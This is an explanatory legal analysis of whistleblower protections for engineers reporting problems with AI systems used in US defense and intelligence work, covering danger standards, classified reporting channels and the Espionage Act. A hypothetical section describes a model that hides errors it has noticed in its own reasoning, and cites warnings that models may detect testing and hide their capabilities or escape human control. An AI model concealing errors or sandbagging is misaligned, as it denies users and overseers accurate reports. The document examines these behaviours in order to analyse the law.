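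The board ruled against her, calling the matter a policy disagreement on which reasonable people could differ. In 2008 the Federal Circuit held that the board had confused disclosures of gross mismanagement, to which the rule about debatable policies applies, with disclosures of danger. An employee who disagrees with a budget may also be disclosing a danger that the budget creates, and the board had to consider that separately.

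In *Chambers v. DOI* (2010), the Federal Circuit returned to the case and held that at least one of Chambers's statements qualified for protection. She had said that accidents were rising on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. The Merit Systems Protection Board reversed her dismissal in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), six and a half years after it took effect. In an earlier round, the board's two members had both ruled against her but disagreed about whether any of her statements qualified.

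She named a road, a staffing shortfall and a harm that was already growing. Had she said only that the force needed more money, that would have been a policy opinion. Similarly, an AI engineer who says "The Army is deploying this model too fast" is giving an opinion about policy. The engineer would be describing a danger by saying "this version gives the wrong grid reference in 3% of summaries, and convoy planners use them."

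Civil service law does not protect communications about lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes the communication reveals a legal violation or another listed problem, according to a Federal Circuit opinion published by FindLaw. The contractor statutes have no such exclusion, but this makes little difference because merely objecting to a lawful policy fits none of their protected categories.

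Officials may describe an engineer's technical dispute as a policy dispute. In a case described in a Merit Systems Protection Board order, a federal employee gave managers his opinions on SABRS3, a sensor system for detecting nuclear explosions from space. He argued that his agency was not complying with the defense act for fiscal 2008 and that the public was in danger. An administrative judge treated his opinions as a policy dispute and rejected the danger claim. This was an early ruling in a case he took to the Federal Circuit. Still, a company's lawyers could use the same argument against an engineer who objects to a choice of model or a testing method.

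### Which AI rules bind defense and intelligence agencies

Few binding rules deal specifically with military AI. The best known is Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department issued the current version in January 2023, and OpenAI's agreement with the department cited it in February 2026. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack.

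The directive also requires realistic testing. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary can waive those reviews for an urgent military need. The secretary can rewrite the directive without Congress's approval, although a 2023 law requires the department to tell the defense committees about changes. The directive applies to weapon systems, so it may not cover AI tools that only recommend targets to people, since many of these are just software that staff consult.

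A framework accompanying President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum banned some uses of AI in defense and intelligence, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. It also barred agencies from removing human control over the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, it required agencies to test the system, assess the risks and maintain human oversight.

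Whether the framework still applies is much less certain. Biden issued the memorandum under his main executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump also told officials to review everything done under that order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. An engineer who wants to allege a breach of the 2024 framework therefore needs to know whether the contracting agency still follows it. The White House budget office's April 2025 AI guidance doesn't replace the framework, because that guidance excludes national security systems.

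In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that favored speed. It created a board that can waive requirements set by department policy rather than statute, and it directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Both changes reduce what an engineer can report as a violation, because officials can waive internal testing rules and contracts that allow any lawful use set fewer limits that could be breached.

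General laws still apply even if AI policy changes. They include the Constitution's limits on searches, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law of armed conflict, and the rules on government contracts. An engineer will often have a stronger claim if she relies on one of these, even if the technology is new.

### When the rule is secret

Some rules that govern an engineer's work may be classified. The 2024 memorandum came with a classified annex, and special access programs can have security instructions that only people inside the program may read. The engineer may suspect a breach of a rule she cannot read, or may know the rule but be unable to show it to her lawyer.

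Secret interpretations of public laws create a similar problem. From 2006, the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls in bulk under a statute that allowed the government to obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court had approved this use of the statute. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that the statute did not authorize the program. A contractor employee who had read only the public law in 2012 could reasonably have believed the program was illegal. A colleague who had seen the secret court's orders would have struggled to show the same belief was reasonable, even though the appeals court later agreed with it.

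The reasonable-belief test helps the less informed employee here because it depends only on facts that she knew or could readily find out. She can't readily find out about a waiver stored in a compartment she can't access. But if a program manager tells her that a valid waiver exists, she needs some reason to doubt it.

Breaches of the secrecy rules can themselves support a strong complaint. The DoD Inspector General examined the case of a contractor employee who worked on several special access programs and reported security violations. Some of his customers were intelligence agencies, but his reports related directly to programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. This probably mattered because the intelligence exception would exclude reports about intelligence work. An AI engineer could make a similar complaint, without having to prove that a model was dangerous, if developers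 trained it on compartmented reports and then gave it to users who weren't authorized to see them.

### A targeting model that failed its tests

Suppose an Army contract requires a model to identify vehicles correctly 95% of the time, but the model is correct only 81% of the time in dusty conditions, and the Army fields it anyway. A unit that checks 400 vehicles a month in those conditions can expect about 76 mistakes instead of the 20 the contract allows.

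The engineer has a good danger claim if soldiers act on those identifications, because she can describe the fault, how often it occurs and how it could kill people, and the harm could happen this month. Her claim may also depend on whether "public health or safety" covers the people at risk. The phrase has no nationality requirement, but a company could argue that Congress did not mean "the public" to include soldiers or foreign civilians in a war zone. She would have a stronger answer if the same model also guided flights over American towns.

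Her claim of a legal violation depends on where the test requirement came from. Under federal law, a major weapons program can't move past limited production until it has completed realistic operational tests, but it doesn't have to pass them. AI software is often bought through a separate process that this law may not cover. If the requirement came from a department policy, a waiver could make the deployment lawful. If it came only from the contract, an authorized official could accept the weaker model.

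The engineer might also be able to allege gross mismanagement. A commander who urgently needs the model and tells users to check every result has made a debatable decision, but hiding the test results from users would be harder to defend. The engineer's complaint will be stronger if she reports the concealment as well as the score.

The military may now have fewer independent testers to document such a failure. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office that oversees operational testing. According to sources cited in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025), he did so at least partly because the office planned to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a missile defense program. The cuts may more often leave the company's own engineers with the only detailed evidence.

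### Accuracy claims the system does not meet

The statutes cover false claims to a customer more clearly than most AI safety concerns because such claims are also a contracting problem. If the company tells the Army that a model is 94% accurate when its logs show 71%, the engineer can report possible fraud without having to show that anyone is in danger.

A dispute over Rhombus Power, a California company that sells AI tools to the military, shows how such a case could arise. According to POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, published in October 2026, Rhombus's chief executive said its platform had forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine "months in advance almost to the day". In a letter to Ukraine's defense minister, he said the forecast was accurate to within 12 hours. After reviewing emails and military assessments and interviewing former employees and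 officials, POGO concluded that the company often failed to deliver what it advertised. Rhombus has worked on classified programs and won a contract worth up to $200 million.

A forecast is harder to check than an accuracy score. If a system issues 40 attack warnings in a year and one comes true, the company can truthfully advertise that success. An engineer's evidence would be the other 39 warnings and anything the company told the customer about them. She would have a stronger case against a specific performance claim that the records contradict than against a vague boast such as "state of the art".

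POGO also found that military officials had warned Rhombus staff, including the chief executive, to stop bypassing official contracting channels. An employee who reported the bypassing could rely on the defense contractor statute, which expressly covers violations in the competition for a contract or its negotiation.

In the summer of 2026, a former Rhombus vice president sued the company, accusing it of failing to report foreign contacts and of mishandling classified information to "falsely inflate" the abilities of products it sold overseas. A spokesperson said an outside law firm had investigated and found no evidence to support the allegations.

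An engineer who reports false claims may also be protected by the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that knowingly seek government money on false grounds and forbids retaliation against people who try to stop them. An employee can sue directly in federal court within three years and can win double back pay. The act has no intelligence exception, so the engineer at the NSA could use it. It also defines a claim broadly enough to cover payments under an other transaction agreement. But because the act is about fraud, it would not help her if the company had been honest about an unsafe model.

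An employee who reports fraud can bring a retaliation claim without first proving the fraud. In April 2025, a federal judge in Idaho let a former employee of an Energy Department contractor proceed with his claim because a jury could find that he believed in good faith that the contractor had committed fraud (Bloomberg Law, *Battelle Energy Whistleblower Can Proceed With Retaliation Claim*, 2025). He believed it had concealed intellectual property to which the government might have been entitled. *Defense Contractor Fired Execs For Flagging Fraud, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) describes a similar dispute over classified work, a lawsuit alleging that a company dismissed two executives for reporting a $1.9 million fraud on a classified contract and kept the manager who was responsible for it.

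### A use that breaks the supplier's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why breaking an AI company's terms may not break the law. The company wanted to keep its limits on the military's use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic refused in February 2026. In March the department labeled Anthropic's products a "supply-chain risk," the two sides went to court, and a judge temporarily blocked the blacklisting, according to Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*. By September the department was nonetheless preparing to move all its classified work off Claude.

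Suppose that, before the break, an engineer had seen a military unit use Claude to build profiles of thousands of Americans from commercially purchased data. The same act could have had a different status under three sets of rules:

- Anthropic's usage policy might have forbidden it. That policy binds the company's customers only through an agreement, and the company could change it.
- If the contract included the limit, the unit would have broken the contract. Anthropic could have complained, stopped the service or sought a legal remedy.
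- Federal law might have allowed it, because Congress has not passed a general ban on agencies buying such data.

The engineer's protection depends mainly on the third set. The defense contractor statute covers violations of law, rule or regulation "related to" a contract, and an ordinary breach of contract probably doesn't count as one of these violations. She would have a better argument if the breached clause repeated a federal regulation, as many clauses in government contracts do.

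She could also allege abuse of authority. An official who knew about the limit and secretly ignored it arguably acted arbitrarily and in a way inconsistent with "the successful performance" of the contract. Or she could allege gross mismanagement, because a supplier that discovers the breach may withdraw a system on which troops depend. Neither argument is certain to succeed. The official could reply that he or she honestly read the clause differently, which would make the matter a disagreement over contract interpretation.

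Under newer agreements, the engineer may not even have a broken promise to report. Google's deal permits use for any lawful government purpose, so the Army's lawful use of a model under such a contract would not breach it, even if an engineer objects. OpenAI's agreement has its three red lines, but a breach of them would raise the same question about whether a contract term is a law or rule.

Anthropic could fight for its limits because it was a large company with lawyers and had something the Pentagon wanted. An engineer has less bargaining power. An employer that also objects to the customer's conduct might welcome her report, but one that wants to keep the contract may prefer not to know about the problem.

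### A lawful use the engineer thinks is wrong

No federal whistleblower statute protects an engineer for objecting on ethical grounds alone, for example because she believes that machines should never choose whom to kill. US law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 permits them if its conditions are met. If a program has met those conditions, her complaint is about policy, and her company can lawfully remove her for making it unless some other law applies. California's SB 53 would not protect her because it excludes risks from lawful federal activity.

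An engineer who opposes autonomous weapons altogether might still know a fact that fits a protected category, such as that the program skipped a required senior review or that operators could not stop the weapon in 2 of 50 trials. She can report either one even if her opposition is her real reason, because protection under the statutes depends on what she disclosed and whether her belief was reasonable.

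Mass data analysis raises more legal uncertainty. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's long-term location history from a phone company. The decision did not settle whether an agency may buy similar records from a data broker. A model that combines those records can reveal where people sleep, worship and seek medical care, at a scale human analysts could not match.

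Because the law is uncertain, an engineer could reasonably believe that such a program violates the Constitution, even if a court later disagrees. But she has to connect the facts to a legal limit, for example by explaining that the program tracks individual Americans for months without a warrant. If she writes only that the analysis is "creepy" or "unethical", the company can easily defend itself.

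### A deceptive model and a small chance of great harm

The hardest case is a model that behaves deceptively. The engineer at the Army command might run 20,000 tests and find 6 (0.03%) in which the model makes an error, identifies it in its written reasoning, and then conceals it from the user. Nobody has died, and no rule forbids an AI model from concealing an error.

In its 2008 *Chambers* opinion, the Federal Circuit set out three considerations for deciding whether a danger is substantial: how likely the harm is, how soon it could occur, and how severe it could be. A danger that could cause harm only in "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify, and a harm in the near future counts more than one in the distant future. The court gave no percentages and did not tell judges to multiply the chance of harm by the number of deaths.

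The engineer can make the danger she describes more specific by estimating the test result's effects in practice. If the command produces 4,000 summaries a day, a concealed error rate of 0.03% gives about 1.2 errors a day, or 438 a year. If 1 in 200 of those errors affects a convoy's route, that makes about 2 dangerous routes a year. If 1 in 10 of those routes leads to an attack that kills five people, the chance of such an attack is roughly 1 in 5 each year.

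A company could challenge every step of that calculation. With only six cases, the true rate could easily be half or double the estimate, and the model may behave differently in real use. The engineer should therefore separate the numbers she measured from those she assumed, and obtain records from convoy planners if she can lawfully do so. A tribunal will want to know how the concealed error could hurt someone, but it doesn't need an exact forecast.

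The table compares her report with two other hypothetical ones. Expected deaths are the chance of the event multiplied by the deaths it would cause.

| What the engineer reports | Chance | Time | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed errors send convoys onto dangerous routes | 1 in 5 | One year | 5 | 1 | Good claim |
| Armed drones ignore a stop command during an exercise | 1 in 50 | Next month | 30 | 0.6 | Fair claim, stronger with test evidence |
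| A future version escapes human control | 1 in 1,000 | Ten years | 100,000 | 100 | Weak claim |

The last report describes by far the greatest expected loss but has the weakest claim to protection. The disaster is unlikely and distant, and the engineer probably can't explain each step that would lead to it from the present model. The Federal Circuit noted earlier rulings that a danger "only potentially arising in the future" is not enough and that the law does not protect a report of a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril".

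A rare danger can still qualify under those words. According to a 1978 Senate report quoted in the same opinion, a general complaint that the Environmental Protection Agency was not doing enough would not qualify, but a nuclear engineer's allegation that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate would. Reactor accidents are rare, but the engineer would not have to wait for one. The allegation was specific because it identified a defect that could cause harm in a well-understood way.

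AI engineers have a harder time supplying the second part. They can show that a model deceived users in a test, but experts disagree about whether or how such behavior could lead to a catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that contractors on a possible government project to build human-level AI may struggle to prove a "substantial and specific danger" because the nature and timing of the risks are difficult to determine in advance. The paper also warns that a model may recognize when people are testing it and hide what it can do. A low rate of bad behavior in tests is then weaker evidence that the real rate is low, but the engineer still has no higher rate to show a court.

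### Protecting beliefs about catastrophe

Hastings-Woodhouse reports that a paper by H. Wu proposes broadening the danger category. The law would protect an employee who reasonably believed that telling the right person would make a catastrophic incident less likely. Current law also uses a reasonable-belief test, but the belief must concern a substantial and specific danger.

That would help the engineer with the 1-in-1,000 concern. She could point to the 6 deceptive test results, explain why a more capable version might do greater damage, and argue that an inspector general or a congressional committee could require better controls. She would not have to show that the disaster was likely or near.

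The main objection is that the proposal would protect speculation. Almost any decision to train, deploy or connect a powerful model could slightly change the chance of a catastrophe, and almost any disclosure might lead somebody to be more careful. The Federal Circuit saw a similar problem in *Chambers*, where any police budget decision could arguably create some risk to public safety. Without a minimum level of danger, an employee could turn a dispute over her project's budget or schedule into a whistleblower case by citing a risk of human extinction.

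Supporters can reply in part that an employee would still need reasonable grounds, and that contractor employees are protected only when they report to listed recipients. They can also argue that investigating a baseless complaint, which an inspector general can close, is better than missing an irreversible catastrophe. But investigators' time is limited, and a company that fears a lawsuit may hesitate to remove an engineer whose work is poor. The proposal would be easier to defend if it also required the engineer to identify some evidence and a plausible way for the catastrophe to happen, so that it protected reports of unlikely dangers but not of general fears.

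Other laws use looser wording. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on California's AI policy, cites the federal railroad law, which protects a good faith report of a "hazardous safety or security condition". It also cites a 2025 Colorado bill that would have covered a "substantial risk" to public safety or security, even if the developer had complied with every law. Neither requires the danger to be "specific". Illinois law keeps the phrase "substantial and specific danger" but requires only a good faith belief. Railroad hazards tend to be familiar and easy to inspect, though, so the railroad law's success would not prove that courts could apply the same wording to AI.

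AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends a reasonable-belief standard and an open list of risks, so that the law covers dangers legislators didn't foresee. An open list would help with a novel danger such as deception, but the law could still exclude improbable dangers by requiring a high likelihood of harm.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is more cautious. It would cover dangers that involve no lawbreaking, which LawAI considers the bill's most important contribution. That coverage extends to national security, so the engineer would not have to argue that soldiers are members of the public. But the bill keeps the words "substantial and specific". Courts would probably interpret them as they did in *Chambers*, and the engineer with the 1-in-1,000 concern could still lose.

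## Where a classified concern may lawfully go

Two sets of rules govern any report about classified AI work. Secrecy law determines who may hear the details, and whistleblower law determines whether the company may punish the engineer for reporting them. A report to a given recipient can comply with one set but not the other. For example, the statute that covers the engineer at the Army command protects a report to any member of Congress, but the member may have no room where she can lawfully discuss a secret network.

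Like the engineer, anyone who hears classified details must have a clearance and a need to know, and the conversation must take place in an approved room or on an approved network. The table covers only cases where the subject of the engineer's concern qualifies for protection and she breaks no secrecy rule.

| Recipient | May hear classified details? | Protected at the Army command? | Protected at the NSA? |
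|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | If cleared for the program | Only if the manager's job includes dealing with misconduct | Yes |
| Company safety team | Usually not | Doubtful | Only a supervisor in her chain of command or responsible for the subject |
| Company board | Cleared directors only | Doubtful | Doubtful, unless the director also heads the company |
| Contracting officer | If cleared for the program | Yes | Only if he or she is a supervisor responsible for the subject |
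| Inspector general | Yes, through a classified channel | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence committees | Yes, under security instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Other members of Congress | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Her own lawyer | Only with a clearance and the agency's approval | No | No |
| A regulator | Rarely | Only if it is a law enforcement agency | No |
| The press | No | No | No |

### Inside the company

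The people best able to diagnose a model's fault often aren't allowed to hear about it. A safety researcher at the company's headquarters may have written the tests needed to find out why the model merges reports, but she can't look at the Army's logs without a clearance. Some of her colleagues can't get one, because the government generally clears only US citizens and AI companies employ many researchers from abroad. OpenAI's promise to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop" solves part of this problem, but those researchers would still need approval for the particular program and, at the NSA, for its compartments.

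The engineer can sometimes report the fault without using classified material by reproducing it elsewhere. She could invent two reports, one about a warehouse fire and one about a road accident, run them through the commercial version of the model on an ordinary computer, and show the safety team the merged summary. That might be enough to get the fault fixed. But she would have to leave out who reads the real summaries and what they do next, the details that make the fault dangerous. The error rate on the secret network may also be classified, and so may a combination of facts that are harmless separately.

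An engineer should not decide alone what she can safely say. The DD 254, a form the government gives the company for each classified contract, specifies the security rules for the work. The company's facility security officer can also arrange for someone to review a draft of her complaint, but the officer works for the company, so asking will probably reveal that she is preparing one. If she guesses wrong and posts a classified detail in the safety team's chat channel, the company must report the breach and isolate the systems that received the detail. The company could then cite the breach, rather than her complaint, as its reason for firing her.

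Whistleblower law may not protect a report to the safety team either. The defense contractor statute protects a report inside the company only if the recipient deals with misconduct, and a company could argue that its safety team looks only for faults in models. At the NSA, a report to the head of safety is more likely to be protected than a report to a junior researcher, because the head may be a supervisor responsible for the subject.

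Security rules require a company's senior manager and main security officials to hold clearances, but the company can formally exclude other directors from classified information. Members of a board committee on AI safety may therefore be unable to learn what the model does for the Army. Outside directors are not employees, so a report to them may not count under the defense contractor statute. The engineer could send the board an unclassified note saying that she has a serious concern about a government program and has reported it to the inspector general. If she also sends the note to the compliance office, at least one recipient will probably qualify under the statute.

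### Contracting officials and inspectors general

A contracting officer may work in an ordinary office and see only the unclassified paperwork. The officer usually has a representative at the site who checks the company's performance. The representative is more likely to have access to the system and probably also counts as someone responsible for overseeing the contract. Contracting officials can press the company to fix a fault, while an inspector general can only recommend a fix. But they may have chosen the model themselves and be reluctant to tell their superiors that it invents locations.

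At the Army command, the NSA and Los Alamos, the safest recipient for classified details is an inspector general. The contractor statutes all list inspectors general, and their offices employ cleared investigators. The Defense Department's hotline accepts complaints over both the internet and classified networks. If the engineer typed secret details into the public web form, she would commit a security violation, even though the inspector general may lawfully receive them. For a special access program, she may first have to make an unclassified call and ask for an investigator with access to the program.

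The engineer can also challenge the classification itself. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment, and it encourages people with authorized access to challenge markings they believe are wrong. The agency should respond within 60 days. If it has not responded within 120 days, she can take the challenge to an interagency panel. The information stays classified in the meantime, so this procedure is too slow for an urgent fault, such as one that could soon send a convoy to the wrong place.

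### The urgent-concern procedure

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets contractor employees take an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees through an inspector general. DeVine (2022), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes three kinds of urgent concern:

- a serious or flagrant failing in the way an agency funds, manages or carries out an intelligence activity that involves classified information, including abuses and breaches of law;
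- a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity, or the deliberate withholding of an important fact;
- a reprisal, or the threat of one, for reporting an urgent concern.

Disagreements about public policy do not count. The engineer at the NSA could argue that merged summaries are a serious deficiency in an intelligence operation, and she would not have to prove a danger to public health or safety. The engineer at the Army command probably could not use this procedure, because moving troops and supplies is not an intelligence activity.

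If the NSA engineer had filed on June 1, 2026, the steps in DeVine's account would have produced these deadlines:

- **June 1.** She gives her complaint to the NSA's inspector general, who receives it on behalf of the Defense Department's inspector general.
- **June 8.** The NSA's inspector general must have passed it to the Defense Department's inspector general.
- **June 15.** The 14 days for deciding whether the complaint is credible end. A credible complaint goes to the agency head with all the supporting material.
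- **June 22.** The agency head's seven days end. The intelligence committees must have received the complaint, with any comments the agency wants to add.

If the 14 days started only when the Defense Department's inspector general received the complaint, the last two deadlines would each fall a week later. The inspector general must tell the engineer about each action on her complaint within three days of taking it. Meanwhile, the engineer can tell a member or staff member of either committee that she has filed a complaint and when, but this permission does not entitle her to describe its contents.

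If the agency head has a conflict of interest, the complaint goes to the committees through the Secretary of Defense. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, fails to forward it or forwards it inaccurately, the engineer can contact the committees herself. She must first send the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of her complaint and notice that she plans to go to Congress. She must then follow the agency head's instructions for protecting classified material.

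As a result, the head of the agency she is complaining about may learn everything before Congress does, and can delay her by not issuing instructions. She can't ask a court to review how the agency handles the complaint. She has to rely on the intelligence contractor statute for protection against reprisal, and it covers only a "lawful disclosure". If she gave the committees classified details without waiting for instructions, her company could argue that she had lost that protection.

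### How a complaint can stall

The best-known failure of this procedure came in 2019. On August 12, an intelligence officer complained to Michael Atkinson, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent. On August 26, 14 days later, he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence.

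The committees should have received it by September 2. But the White House counsel's office told Maguire that executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep certain communications confidential, covered much of the complaint. Maguire's office also consulted the Justice Department. As DeVine recounts, the department's lawyers reasoned that the president is not a member of the intelligence community and that his conversation with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity. They concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern and that Maguire did not have to forward it.

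Atkinson had a separate duty to report to the committees any disagreements he could not resolve with the director, so he told them that a complaint existed. They received the complaint itself on September 25, after a subpoena and heavy press coverage. That was 44 days after the officer filed it, but the statute allowed 21. Trump fired Atkinson the following April.

An agency's lawyers could raise similar objections to a report about AI, saying that a defect in a commercial model is not an intelligence activity, or that officials' discussions about using the model are privileged. In 2022, Congress weakened the first objection by giving inspectors general "sole authority" to decide what counts as an urgent concern, but it did not resolve how far executive privilege extends. To protect vital national security interests, the Director of National Intelligence can also stop an investigation by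 the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, but must explain the decision to the committees within seven days.

A more recent dispute concerned the security guidance for taking a complaint to Congress. In May 2025, an intelligence official filed a highly classified complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. The inspector general's office found the allegations about Gabbard herself not credible, but the official still wanted to take them to the congressional intelligence committees. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the official's lawyer had accused Gabbard's office of delaying the complaint by not providing the guidance. Gabbard denied wrongdoing and said she had learned only in December that she needed to provide it. The inspector general showed the complaint to a small group of congressional leaders that February, more than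 eight months after the official filed it.

The Senate intelligence committee's proposal to give inspectors general seven days to provide such guidance would address that kind of delay. It would not help if the White House then claimed privilege over part of the complaint.

### Other members of Congress

The government treats members of Congress as eligible for access because of their office, so they don't undergo clearance investigations. They still need a reason to see particular information, and most of their offices aren't equipped to hold secret papers. The engineer at the Army command would be safest giving her senator an unclassified outline and asking for a secure meeting with cleared staff, most likely from the Armed Services Committee. The defense contractor statute protects the outline if it reveals a qualifying problem.

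Congress and the president disagree about who controls Congress's access to classified information. In the 1998 act, Congress declared that it has a "need to know" about allegations of wrongdoing in the executive branch. DeVine notes that presidents have claimed constitutional authority to review and limit the disclosure of classified information to Congress. The courts have not settled this constitutional question, so an engineer who relies on Congress's view and gives classified information to a member without permission risks prosecution.

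### The November 2026 executive order

On November 20, 2026, shortly after Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, President Trump signed *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026), an order on what contractors may tell lawmakers. Contractors and subcontractors must immediately notify the White House and their contracting agency of "any pending or future congressional request" about their work or communications with the executive branch, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026). They must also obey instructions to withhold communications the administration considers privileged.

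A company that refuses could lose its contracts or its eligibility for new ones. The order directs agencies to consider these penalties but doesn't impose them automatically (Higham, 2026, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*). It also makes contractors responsible for their subcontractors' compliance (Inquisitr, 2026, *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress*). A company such as Palantir would therefore have a reason to monitor how its AI suppliers respond to Congress.

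Critics disagree about whether the order affects an engineer who goes to Congress on her own. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, calls it unconstitutional and says it restricts the speech of contractors' employees. Gosztola (2026) argues in *Trump Order May Silence Lead Azide Whistleblowers* that it threatens the livelihood of any such employee who approaches Congress independently. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, also considers the order unconstitutional, but she distinguishes the whistleblower from the company. She wrote that whistleblower law forbids reprisal for disclosing misconduct to Congress but does not protect a company that loses a contract for answering an oversight request (Will, 2026, *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*).

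Tillipman's distinction fits the order's wording better. The duty to notify applies to contractors and subcontractors and starts with a request from Congress, and the penalties concern government contracts. The stated policy is to prevent "uncoordinated disclosures of information pursuant to congressional requests". An engineer who writes to a committee unprompted is not answering a request, and none of the passages quoted in these news reports mentions her situation. An executive order also can't repeal the statutes that protect her reports to Congress. The order therefore does not appear to cover an individual employee's own disclosure or to make it lawful to punish her for it.

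The order could still affect her indirectly. If a committee wrote to her company about her report, the company would have to tell the White House, and a detailed letter might reveal who had spoken. If the committee asked her for documents, the company might say that the order now covered her answer. A self-employed engineer with her own subcontract would count as a subcontractor and would have to notify the White House herself.

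Companies may also apply the order more broadly than its wording requires. Will quotes a passage about preventing "unauthorized disclosure, including to members of Congress", and a cautious company could respond by telling staff to get approval from company lawyers before any contact with Congress. The White House budget office must write compliance guidance, which could state that the order does not cover lawful whistleblowing.

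### Lawyers, regulators and reporters

Attorney-client privilege keeps an engineer's conversations with her lawyer confidential, but it doesn't authorize her to tell the lawyer classified information. The lawyer needs a clearance, which few employment lawyers have, and the agency must agree that the lawyer needs to know the information. That agency may be the one she is complaining about. In 2025, President Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, who had represented the Ukraine complainant, but a federal judge blocked the revocation that December.

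A lawyer without a clearance can help with the unclassified facts, such as the dates, the type of contract, the dismissal letter and the people the engineer is thinking of telling. It makes sense to hire one before filing anything, because choosing the wrong recipient is hard to correct. But the contractor statutes do not list private lawyers as recipients, so the engineer also has to report the problem to a listed recipient.

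Regulators such as the SEC and California's attorney general may receive some reports about AI companies, but they too are not allowed to receive the Army's classified logs. For suspected contract fraud, an FBI agent with the right clearance would be a better choice, because law enforcement agencies are on the defense contractor statute's list of permitted recipients. The Commerce Department's center for testing advanced AI models is not on the contractor statutes' lists, although its staff might understand the fault better than anyone at the FBI.

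Reporters have no authority to receive classified information, and the contractor statutes do not protect giving them unclassified information either. Robert MacLean, the air marshal who gave unclassified information to a television reporter, won his case under the law for civil servants, but a contractor employee who did something similar would have no claim under the contractor statutes.

### The Espionage Act

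The main criminal law against leaks is the Espionage Act of 1917. It forbids people with lawful access to national defense information from willfully giving it to anyone not entitled to receive it. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. If the information was passed on by word of mouth, prosecutors must also show that the defendant had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Courts have not required this proof for documents.

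A related section covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence, including much of the NSA's work. It doesn't require proof that a disclosure could do harm. The Atomic Energy Act has its own penalties for disclosing Restricted Data, which the engineer at Los Alamos might handle. A contractor employee also commits a crime if she takes classified documents home without authority and intends to keep them there, even if she shows them to nobody. An engineer who wants to preserve the logs should therefore leave them on the classified system and tell the inspector general where they are.

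The Espionage Act has no public-interest defense. A jury cannot acquit someone on the ground that the public benefited more than national security suffered, and judges generally exclude evidence of good motives as irrelevant to guilt. In 1984, Samuel Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst, gave a British magazine satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard. He argued that Congress had meant the act for spies, not for people who inform the press, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1988.

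Daniel Hale's case is closer to the engineer's situation because he worked for a contractor, at the agency responsible for satellite imagery. He gave a reporter classified documents about drone strikes, some of which showed that many of the people killed in one campaign were not the intended targets. Hale said he acted out of conscience. He pleaded guilty, and in 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison.

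Supporters of a public-interest defense argue that current law lets officials hide their own wrongdoing and then prosecute whoever reveals it. Opponents reply that one employee sees only part of a program and can't judge what an adversary would learn, and that a trial about the public interest would expose more secrets. The opponents' first point is a good reason for sending the employee to a cleared investigator, but it is less persuasive if the investigator ignored her. A law could limit the defense to people who first used an official channel, though courts would still have to handle classified evidence at trial.

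The contractor statutes provide no exception to these criminal laws. The federal procurement rule *3.902 Classified information* repeats the civilian contractor statute's limit on disclosing classified information, and the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2013 set the same limit for the defense contractor statute. An engineer who reports to a recipient listed in the statute could therefore still commit a crime by disclosing too much.

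### What nondisclosure agreements must say

An engineer with doubts is likely to look first at the agreements she signed. Since 2012, Congress has therefore required an agency's agreements with its own employees to state that they don't override existing rights to communicate with Congress, report to an inspector general or use other whistleblower protections.

The 2012 law requires less of agreements signed by people outside the government who take part in intelligence work. These agreements must make clear that they do not bar disclosures to Congress or an authorized official that are "essential to reporting a substantial violation of law", but they need not mention danger or mismanagement. The engineer at the NSA could read an agreement that complied with this rule and wrongly conclude that she couldn't report the merged summaries because they break no law.

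Some nondisclosure agreements lack the basic whistleblower wording. In August 2026, the NSA's inspector general found that the agency's agreements did not comply with whistleblower law, according to Wagner (2026) in *Watchdog*. Wagner also reported that the agency routinely fails to educate its workers about their whistleblower rights. The missing wording may stop the agency from enforcing an agreement against a civil servant, but it does not affect the Espionage Act, which applies whether or not a person has signed one.

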